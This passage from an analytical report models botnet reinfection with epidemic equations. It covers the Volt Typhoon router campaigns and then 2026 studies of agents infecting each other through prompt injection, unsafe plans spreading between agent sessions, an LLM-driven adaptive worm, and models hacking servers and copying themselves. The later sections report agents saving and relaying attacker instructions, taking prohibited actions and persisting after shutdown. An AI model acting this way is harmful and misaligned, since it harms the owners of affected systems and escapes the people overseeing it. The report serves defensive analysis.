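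The timing suggests that the operators were reacting to the takedown, although some of their activity started too early for that. On 5 December, the day before the first FBI warrant was signed, they brought a backup control server online and attacked about 171 ProSAFE firewalls. They may have been planning to expand anyway, but the jump to about 2,100 targets on 8 December is hard to explain without the takedown.

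Black Lotus Labs also gives a "net reinfection rate" of 20.69%, the share of devices (630 of the 3,045) that communicated with the attack server on more than one day in December. The figure doesn't measure reinfection as defined here. A device could have been contacted twice because the first attack failed, and the researchers didn't confirm that each contact led to an infection. The FBI had cleaned only hundreds of routers, so most of the 3,045 devices can't have been among them.

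The attempt seems to have failed. Lumen blocked traffic to the operators' servers in December and again in January, and Black Lotus Labs then saw no new control servers for the rest of January. But the routers had not become immune, and the Department of Justice warned that they remained vulnerable to Volt Typhoon and others. Blocking the servers had reduced ε, the hazard from outside, but the operators could raise it again by setting up new servers.

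Volt Typhoon was apparently rebuilding the KV botnet by November 2024, according to Cyber Daily's *Volt Typhoon resurrects KV botnet following FBI takedown* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *Volt Typhoon returns with renewed botnet following January takedown* attributes the finding to the security company SecurityScorecard. The group was again associated with NetGear ProSAFE firewalls and old Cisco routers, which suggests it was drawing on the same population of devices, but not necessarily the same individual ones.

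The number of cleaned devices that are retaken could depend heavily on how the operators choose targets. Suppose the FBI had cleaned 300 ProSAFE firewalls, all of them still online and since restarted, and the operators then rebuilt a botnet of 300. If they chose at random from the 6,613 that Black Lotus Labs counted worldwide, only about 14 would be devices they had held before. If they worked from a list of past victims, all 300 could be. The FBI had to identify the routers it cleaned to notify their owners, so checking the same routers a year later could show which method the operators used.

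TheMoon, router malware first seen in 2014, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Cybersecurity Help (2024) reports that researchers had thought it neutralised, but it was on more than 40,000 devices in 88 countries by early 2024. In March, a campaign targeted over 6,000 ASUS routers in less than three days. At that pace, the operators could try 40,000 routers in about three weeks, so they would not have needed to retake any old devices to rebuild.

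Operators don't always recover from a takedown, even when they notice it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes an operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices controlled by another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon. The group tried to stop the FBI during the operation but failed.

Several groups can also share a router, so a cleanup aimed at one of them may leave the others in place. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* reports that in January 2024 the FBI acted against a network of hundreds of routers used by Russian military intelligence. LevelBlue Labs' *Ngioweb Remains Active 7 Years Later* cites an investigation by the security company Trend Micro that found a spam gang and the operators of Ngioweb malware on some of the same infected systems. If the FBI removed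 only the Russian group's access to such a router and the group later returned, a record of that group alone would show a reinfection, even though the router had never been free of malware.

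## Experiments with AI agents: spread, cleanup and recapture

People ran the attacks on SharePoint servers and routers and decided whether to retake machines they had lost. In 2026, researchers tested attacks in which a language model makes these decisions. In some tests, the infected host is an AI agent that has accepted harmful instructions and passes them on to other agents. In others, it is an ordinary computer that an AI-driven worm has broken into. Results for agents don't apply directly to computers, because cleaning an agent means removing the instructions from its files or conversation, while cleaning a computer means removing the worm and any access it has set up.

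### Agents that infect each other through messages

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. The agent can run commands, edit files and exchange messages with people and other agents, and it rereads its saved instructions at the start of every session. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw and tested it in an isolated network. An infected agent tries to persuade a clean one to save the attacker's instructions by sending them directly, sharing a web page or recommending an add-on. A trial succeeded only if the clean agent saved the instructions, carried out a harmful task after a restart, and passed the instructions on during an ordinary conversation.

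Across five language models, 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The success rate was 82% for add-ons, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

An agent that refused one infection attempt could still be infected by a later one. The infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, and retries raised the success rate from 22% to 40% with Kimi-K2.5 and from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2. In SIS and SIR models, an agent that has refused therefore still belongs in the susceptible compartment.

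Restarting an infected OpenClaw agent doesn't clean it, because the agent reads the harmful instructions again when it starts. In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times each, and no agent removed the instructions. The agents repeated the harmful task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route of infection. The cleanup rate therefore depends on whether a person notices and deletes the instructions. Nobody did this in the trials, so the trials provide no evidence on reinfection. They also appear to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the model that was easiest to infect.

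The attack weakens when agents have to restate the instructions in their own words. In chains of up to five agents, the attack reached an average of 3.0 agents through direct messages, 4.1 through web pages and 4.8 through add-ons. Each direct message succeeded 74% of the time. If that rate had held at every step, the average chain would have been only 2.2 agents long, so most failures must have come late, after repeated rewording had made the instructions vaguer. A constant beta would overestimate how far this version spreads.

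### A projection with an assumed cleanup rate

Zhang and colleagues used an SIS model to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. Let k be the number of agents that an infected agent contacts per cycle (a round of interaction, not a fixed length of time), a the share of contacts that succeed, and c the share of infected agents that owners clean per cycle. As continuous rates, beta is ln(1 + ka) and gamma is −ln(1 − c), so the endemic level is

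$$i^* = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1+ka)}$$

With k at 5 and c at 5%, between 95% and 97% of agents are infected in the long run, depending on the language model. With c at 50%, the range is 37% to 58%.

Only the success rate, a, comes from the experiments. The researchers chose the 5% cleanup rate to represent occasional manual oversight, and they assumed that every cleaned agent is immediately susceptible again. In their model, the infection dies out if owners clean more than ka/(1 + ka) of the infected agents per cycle, although they conclude that frequent cleanup alone can't prevent a widespread infection. This threshold is 76% at the average success rate, which would be hard to reach if a cycle lasts a minute but might be possible if it lasts a week.

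The projection also leaves out some agents that spread the infection. Kimi-K2.5 often saved the instructions but refused to carry out the harmful task. It passed the instructions on in 55% of trials, but only 40% of trials counted as successes. Using 55% instead of 40% raises Kimi-K2.5's projected endemic level from 37% to 48% when owners clean half the infected agents per cycle.

### Isolation as immunity

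OpenClaw has an optional setting that runs an agent's tools in a temporary, isolated environment. Any change the agent makes to its saved instructions disappears when the session ends. In tests with four models, this setting reduced infections to zero. An owner who deletes the harmful instructions and then turns on isolation therefore moves the agent from I to R. Deleting the instructions without turning on isolation moves it from I to S. Turning on isolation without deleting the instructions probably leaves the agent infected, because they are still in the original file.

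A setting that restricts which commands an agent can run does much less to stop the spread. It blocked the harmful task in every trial, but 75% of agents still saved the instructions and 70% passed them on. Someone who checked only for the harmful task would count these agents as immune, although they are still infected (I).

Written warnings give leaky protection. The strongest warning, which told agents never to change their own files on instructions from outsiders, reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%, making each contact 57% as likely to succeed as before. But even if every agent had this warning, the SIS projection with 5% cleanup would still settle at 95% infected.

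The projection changes much more if some cleanups include isolation. The SIRS formula divides the SIS endemic level by 1 + pγ/ω. The table applies this formula to the average success rate of 63%, assuming five contacts per cycle and isolation that lasts an average of 100 cycles before an owner turns it off. The table's values are illustrative calculations, not results from Zhang and colleagues.

| Cleanups that include isolation (p) | 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned per cycle |
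|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 51% |
| 10% | 64% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| All | 16% | 0.7% |

Without immunity, raising the cleanup share from 5% to 50% per cycle only about halves the infection. If one cleanup in ten includes isolation, the same increase reduces the infection by 90%, because faster cleanup also makes agents immune faster. If owners never turn isolation off, the infection eventually dies out in every row except the first.

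Isolation can also prevent an outbreak if enough agents have it from the start. With 5% cleanup per cycle, more than 96% of agents would need it. Zhang and colleagues recommend making it the default, but at that cleanup rate, the default would not prevent an outbreak if 10% of owners turned it off.

The true values of p and ω are unknown. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had isolation turned on. This suggests that few agents have it before an infection, but owners might be more willing to use it after one. Some might later turn it off again. One operator, who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on a different safeguard that asks for approval of commands, went back to an older version of the program.

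The projection ignores a weak point in two of the routes. Web pages and add-ons spread the attack by sending agents to the same page or package. If the hosting company or the add-on marketplace removes that page or package, the route closes for every agent at once, including those that nobody has cleaned. An attacker could publish a replacement, so the protection might be temporary.

A defense that stops one version of the attack may not stop the next. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to Hermes Agent, a similar program that scans add-ons before installing them. The scanner blocked every original version, but altered versions got past it, and 57% of 60 trials succeeded.

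### Sessions that recover without lasting immunity

An agent can also become infected without any change to its saved files. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from the technology company Tencent, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe how an unsafe plan could spread between agent sessions. A session counts as infected while it follows such a plan, for example one to obtain restricted answers instead of solving a problem. It recovers if the agent abandons the plan or someone isolates or resets the session.

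Because the plan is in the session's conversation, a reset can remove it, much as a restart removes Mirai from a camera's memory. But the reset doesn't change the underlying language model, so the agent may accept the plan again. Wu and colleagues therefore let recovered sessions become susceptible again. Their model is closer to SIRS than to SIR, but they don't specify how quickly sessions lose their protection.

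When all agents are alike, their model gives

$$R_0 = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\,q$$

where λ is the rate at which an infected session passes the plan to others and q is the chance that a recipient adopts it. The researchers tested adoption by giving agents a half-finished task in which an earlier agent was about to take a prohibited action, and telling them to continue. Across four model setups with 20 scenarios each, the agents took the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks.

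If q is 0.40, R0 is above 1 when an infected session passes the plan to more than 2.5 others on average before it recovers. If q is 0.95, the threshold is about 1.1. Wu and colleagues measured neither the contact rate nor the recovery rate, so they can't tell whether a real group of agents would cross this threshold. They also counted harmful actions without checking whether agents passed the plan on.

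An agent that takes no harmful actions hasn't necessarily recovered. In 60 trials with only part of the earlier agent's work, a DeepSeek model never took the harmful action, but it never completed the task safely either. It timed out in 22 trials and left the task unresolved in the other 38. Counting these trials as recoveries would overestimate gamma, just as counting silent computers as clean does.

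Shared storage could reinfect a session even after every other infected session has ended. Wu and colleagues examined public systems for testing AI agents and found shared networks, files and accounts that could connect supposedly separate sessions, sometimes ones running at different times. If an unsafe plan stays in a shared file, a newly reset session could read it. Neither SIS nor SIR has a transition for infection from storage, whether the source is a shared file or an infected backup. Deleting the file or giving each session its own storage would remove the source.

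The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one of the incidents that prompted the paper. Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found about 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unauthorised message board and about 700 taking part in the attack. They note that agents could have discovered the board independently, so its use doesn't prove that one agent led another to it. Their summary doesn't describe defenders removing agents that later regained access, so it provides no evidence of recapture.

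### A worm that chooses its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to examine each computer and devise an attack. If one approach fails, the worm tries another. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable GPU, it can run the model there, and copies of the worm on other computers can send requests to that model.

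The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted weakness, and let it run for seven days. On average, it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. Three machines had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the training of the worm's language model had ended, and 41 of 67 attacks on them succeeded. The worm developed these attacks using published descriptions of the flaws and did not discover the flaws itself.

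Guan and colleagues state that surviving copies can retake machines that defenders have cleaned. The 15 main runs didn't test this, because nobody cleaned or patched the machines as part of the experiment. The main results also give a running total of the machines the worm had reached, so infecting the same machine again would not change the total, as with the WannaCry recordings.

Another run came closer to a test. The researchers had mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of infections. The researchers excluded this run from their main results.

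The second wave fits the SIS model, which predicts that infections will return if a cleanup removes nearly all of them but leaves the machines vulnerable. The paper doesn't list which machines were infected in each wave, but if both waves reached more than half of the 33, some machines must have been infected twice. Even then, the second infection might not count as reinfection, because the researchers report stopping the worm's running processes, which may have left files or other access in place. They don't mention changing the passwords or patching the machines, so the accident provides no evidence on whether a full cleanup would have prevented the second wave.

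In two other runs, the worm set up a machine to restart it after someone stopped it, which counts as a relapse rather than a reinfection. In one of these runs, the copy came back after the original process had ended.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could restore all but one of the infected machines to a clean state, patch a random half of the restored machines, and record every later infection. Comparing the patched machines with the unpatched ones would show how well the patches protect. Comparing the unpatched machines with similar ones that the worm had never infected would give the relative susceptibility, σ.

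### Effects on immunity and susceptibility

A worm with one fixed exploit can't reinfect a machine once the owner has patched the flaw it uses, but an adaptive worm may find another way in, which lowers the immune share, p. If a machine has five weaknesses that the worm could use, and a cleanup has an independent 90% chance of closing each, the chance of closing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the owner fixes only the weakness that the worm used the first time, p is zero for machines like this one.

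In the experiment with 33 machines, the researchers planted one known attack path on each machine, so the results don't show how often real computers have a second way in. On 22 of the machines, the path had two stages, breaking in and then gaining administrator access. Closing the first stage would have blocked the planted path, but closing only the second might not have stopped the worm, because the worm doesn't strictly need administrator access to copy itself.

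Partial patching may also lower σ less against an adaptive worm than against one that picks exploits at random. If the owner patches all the flaws but one, an adaptive worm can keep trying until it finds the one that remains. The patches slow it down, but σ could still be close to 1 if the worm has enough time for each target.

Stolen passwords can raise either σ or the spread rate, beta. A stolen password that works only on the infected machine raises σ. If the same password works across a network, the theft exposes every machine that accepts it, including those never infected, so beta rises but σ may still be 1. Several of the planted attack paths depended on reused passwords, and copies of the worm shared any passwords they found.

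Changing the password on the cleaned machine stops the worm from using the old one there. But if the new password is also stored on another infected machine, the worm can steal that one too. Owners therefore need to remove the worm from machines that store the password before relying on the new one, as with the stolen SharePoint keys.

New flaws raise the immunity-loss rate, ω. An adaptive worm that can read new security advisories doesn't need its developers to add exploits. Suppose the developers of an ordinary worm add a suitable exploit once every two years, so ω is 0.5 a year. If an adaptive worm can use 12 new flaws a year and owners patch three quarters of them in time, ω is 3 a year.

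This difference raises the endemic level from 0.9% to 5.1% when R0 is 3, the cleanup rate is 0.1 a day and p is 100%. The 5.1% figure is probably too high, because the SIRS formula leaves out the possibility that an owner protects a machine again by installing a late patch before the worm infects it.

Human attackers can also use new flaws quickly. Guan and colleagues cite a report that attackers exploited one of their three recent test cases within ten hours of its disclosure. However, copies of an adaptive worm already inside a network could start using a new flaw without a person preparing a new attack.

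### Copies outside the network

A network can stay at risk after all its machines are clean if the worm is still running elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, tested whether a language model could set up an independent copy on another server. The model had to break into the server, transfer a complete language model to it, and get the copy to answer requests.

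| Model carrying out the attack | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Their success rates therefore apply only to the first step, and further spread would have depended on the Qwen copy. The servers had different weaknesses, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

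In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the initial prompt. Air and colleagues gave each copy only one next target, so the test doesn't measure R0. At success rates of 6% to 19%, a copy would have to attack about 5 to 17 suitable servers to produce one new working copy on average.

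The experiments measured first infections, so they don't show whether a copy would return to a server after its owner cleaned it. They suggest how ε, the hazard of infection from outside the network, could persist without the attacker's own servers. A copy with its own language model can keep running after defenders shut down the machine it came from. If it can still reach a cleaned server with an unpatched flaw, it could reinfect that server even when no other machine on the server's network is infected.

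### What could prevent recapture

Both machine experiments made spreading easier than it would be on a well-defended network. Air and colleagues put one simple weakness on each target, named the target in the prompt, and left out defences such as intrusion detection. They think the main obstacle to spread on the internet is likely to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Guan and colleagues used no security software and let every machine reach all the others.

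Dividing a network into segments can protect even an unpatched machine after cleanup. If all the infected machines are in another segment and can't connect to the cleaned machine, its hazard of reinfection from them is zero. The machine is still susceptible, so the protection ends if someone removes the barrier or brings an infected laptop into the segment.

Revoking stolen credentials can also prevent recapture if the worm has no other way in. In the accidental run, new administrator passwords might have stopped or slowed the second wave. They would not have protected machines that also had the planted weaknesses, because in the main runs the worm could spread without administrator passwords.

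In the main runs, 44% of the adaptive worm's attempts to gain administrator access succeeded, and on four of the 33 machines the rate was below 10%. Most failures came from errors in the attack code, so a better language model would probably succeed more often. Repeated attempts already made up for some of the errors. For example, the worm made 64 attempts on one machine across the 15 runs and succeeded four times.

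A surviving copy of the worm might retake a cleaned machine more easily if it has stored which attack worked. But it might instead ignore the machine, because copies avoid targets that other copies have already taken, and an outdated record could make a cleaned machine look still infected. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, so σ could be above or below 1 even before the owner patches anything.

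The adaptive worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the language model. That gives defenders more time to patch machines than they had with Code Red, which spread across the internet in less than a day. Faster models and hardware would make the worm spread faster.

The number of infected machines rose at a roughly constant rate at first, whereas in SIS and SIR early growth speeds up as more machines spread the infection. This may be because Guan and colleagues ran the language model in the main experiments on shared GPUs, which could process only about ten requests at a time for each network, so more infected machines didn't necessarily mean more attacks. A beta estimated from these runs could therefore be wrong for a worm that has to find its own GPUs.

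If GPUs do limit the spread, defenders could slow reinfection by first cleaning the machines that run the language model. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to switch to another GPU when one becomes unavailable, but it would still need to reach at least one. In the main runs, the shared GPUs were outside the network under attack, so the results don't show whether the worm would have kept spreading if defenders had removed it from every GPU machine.
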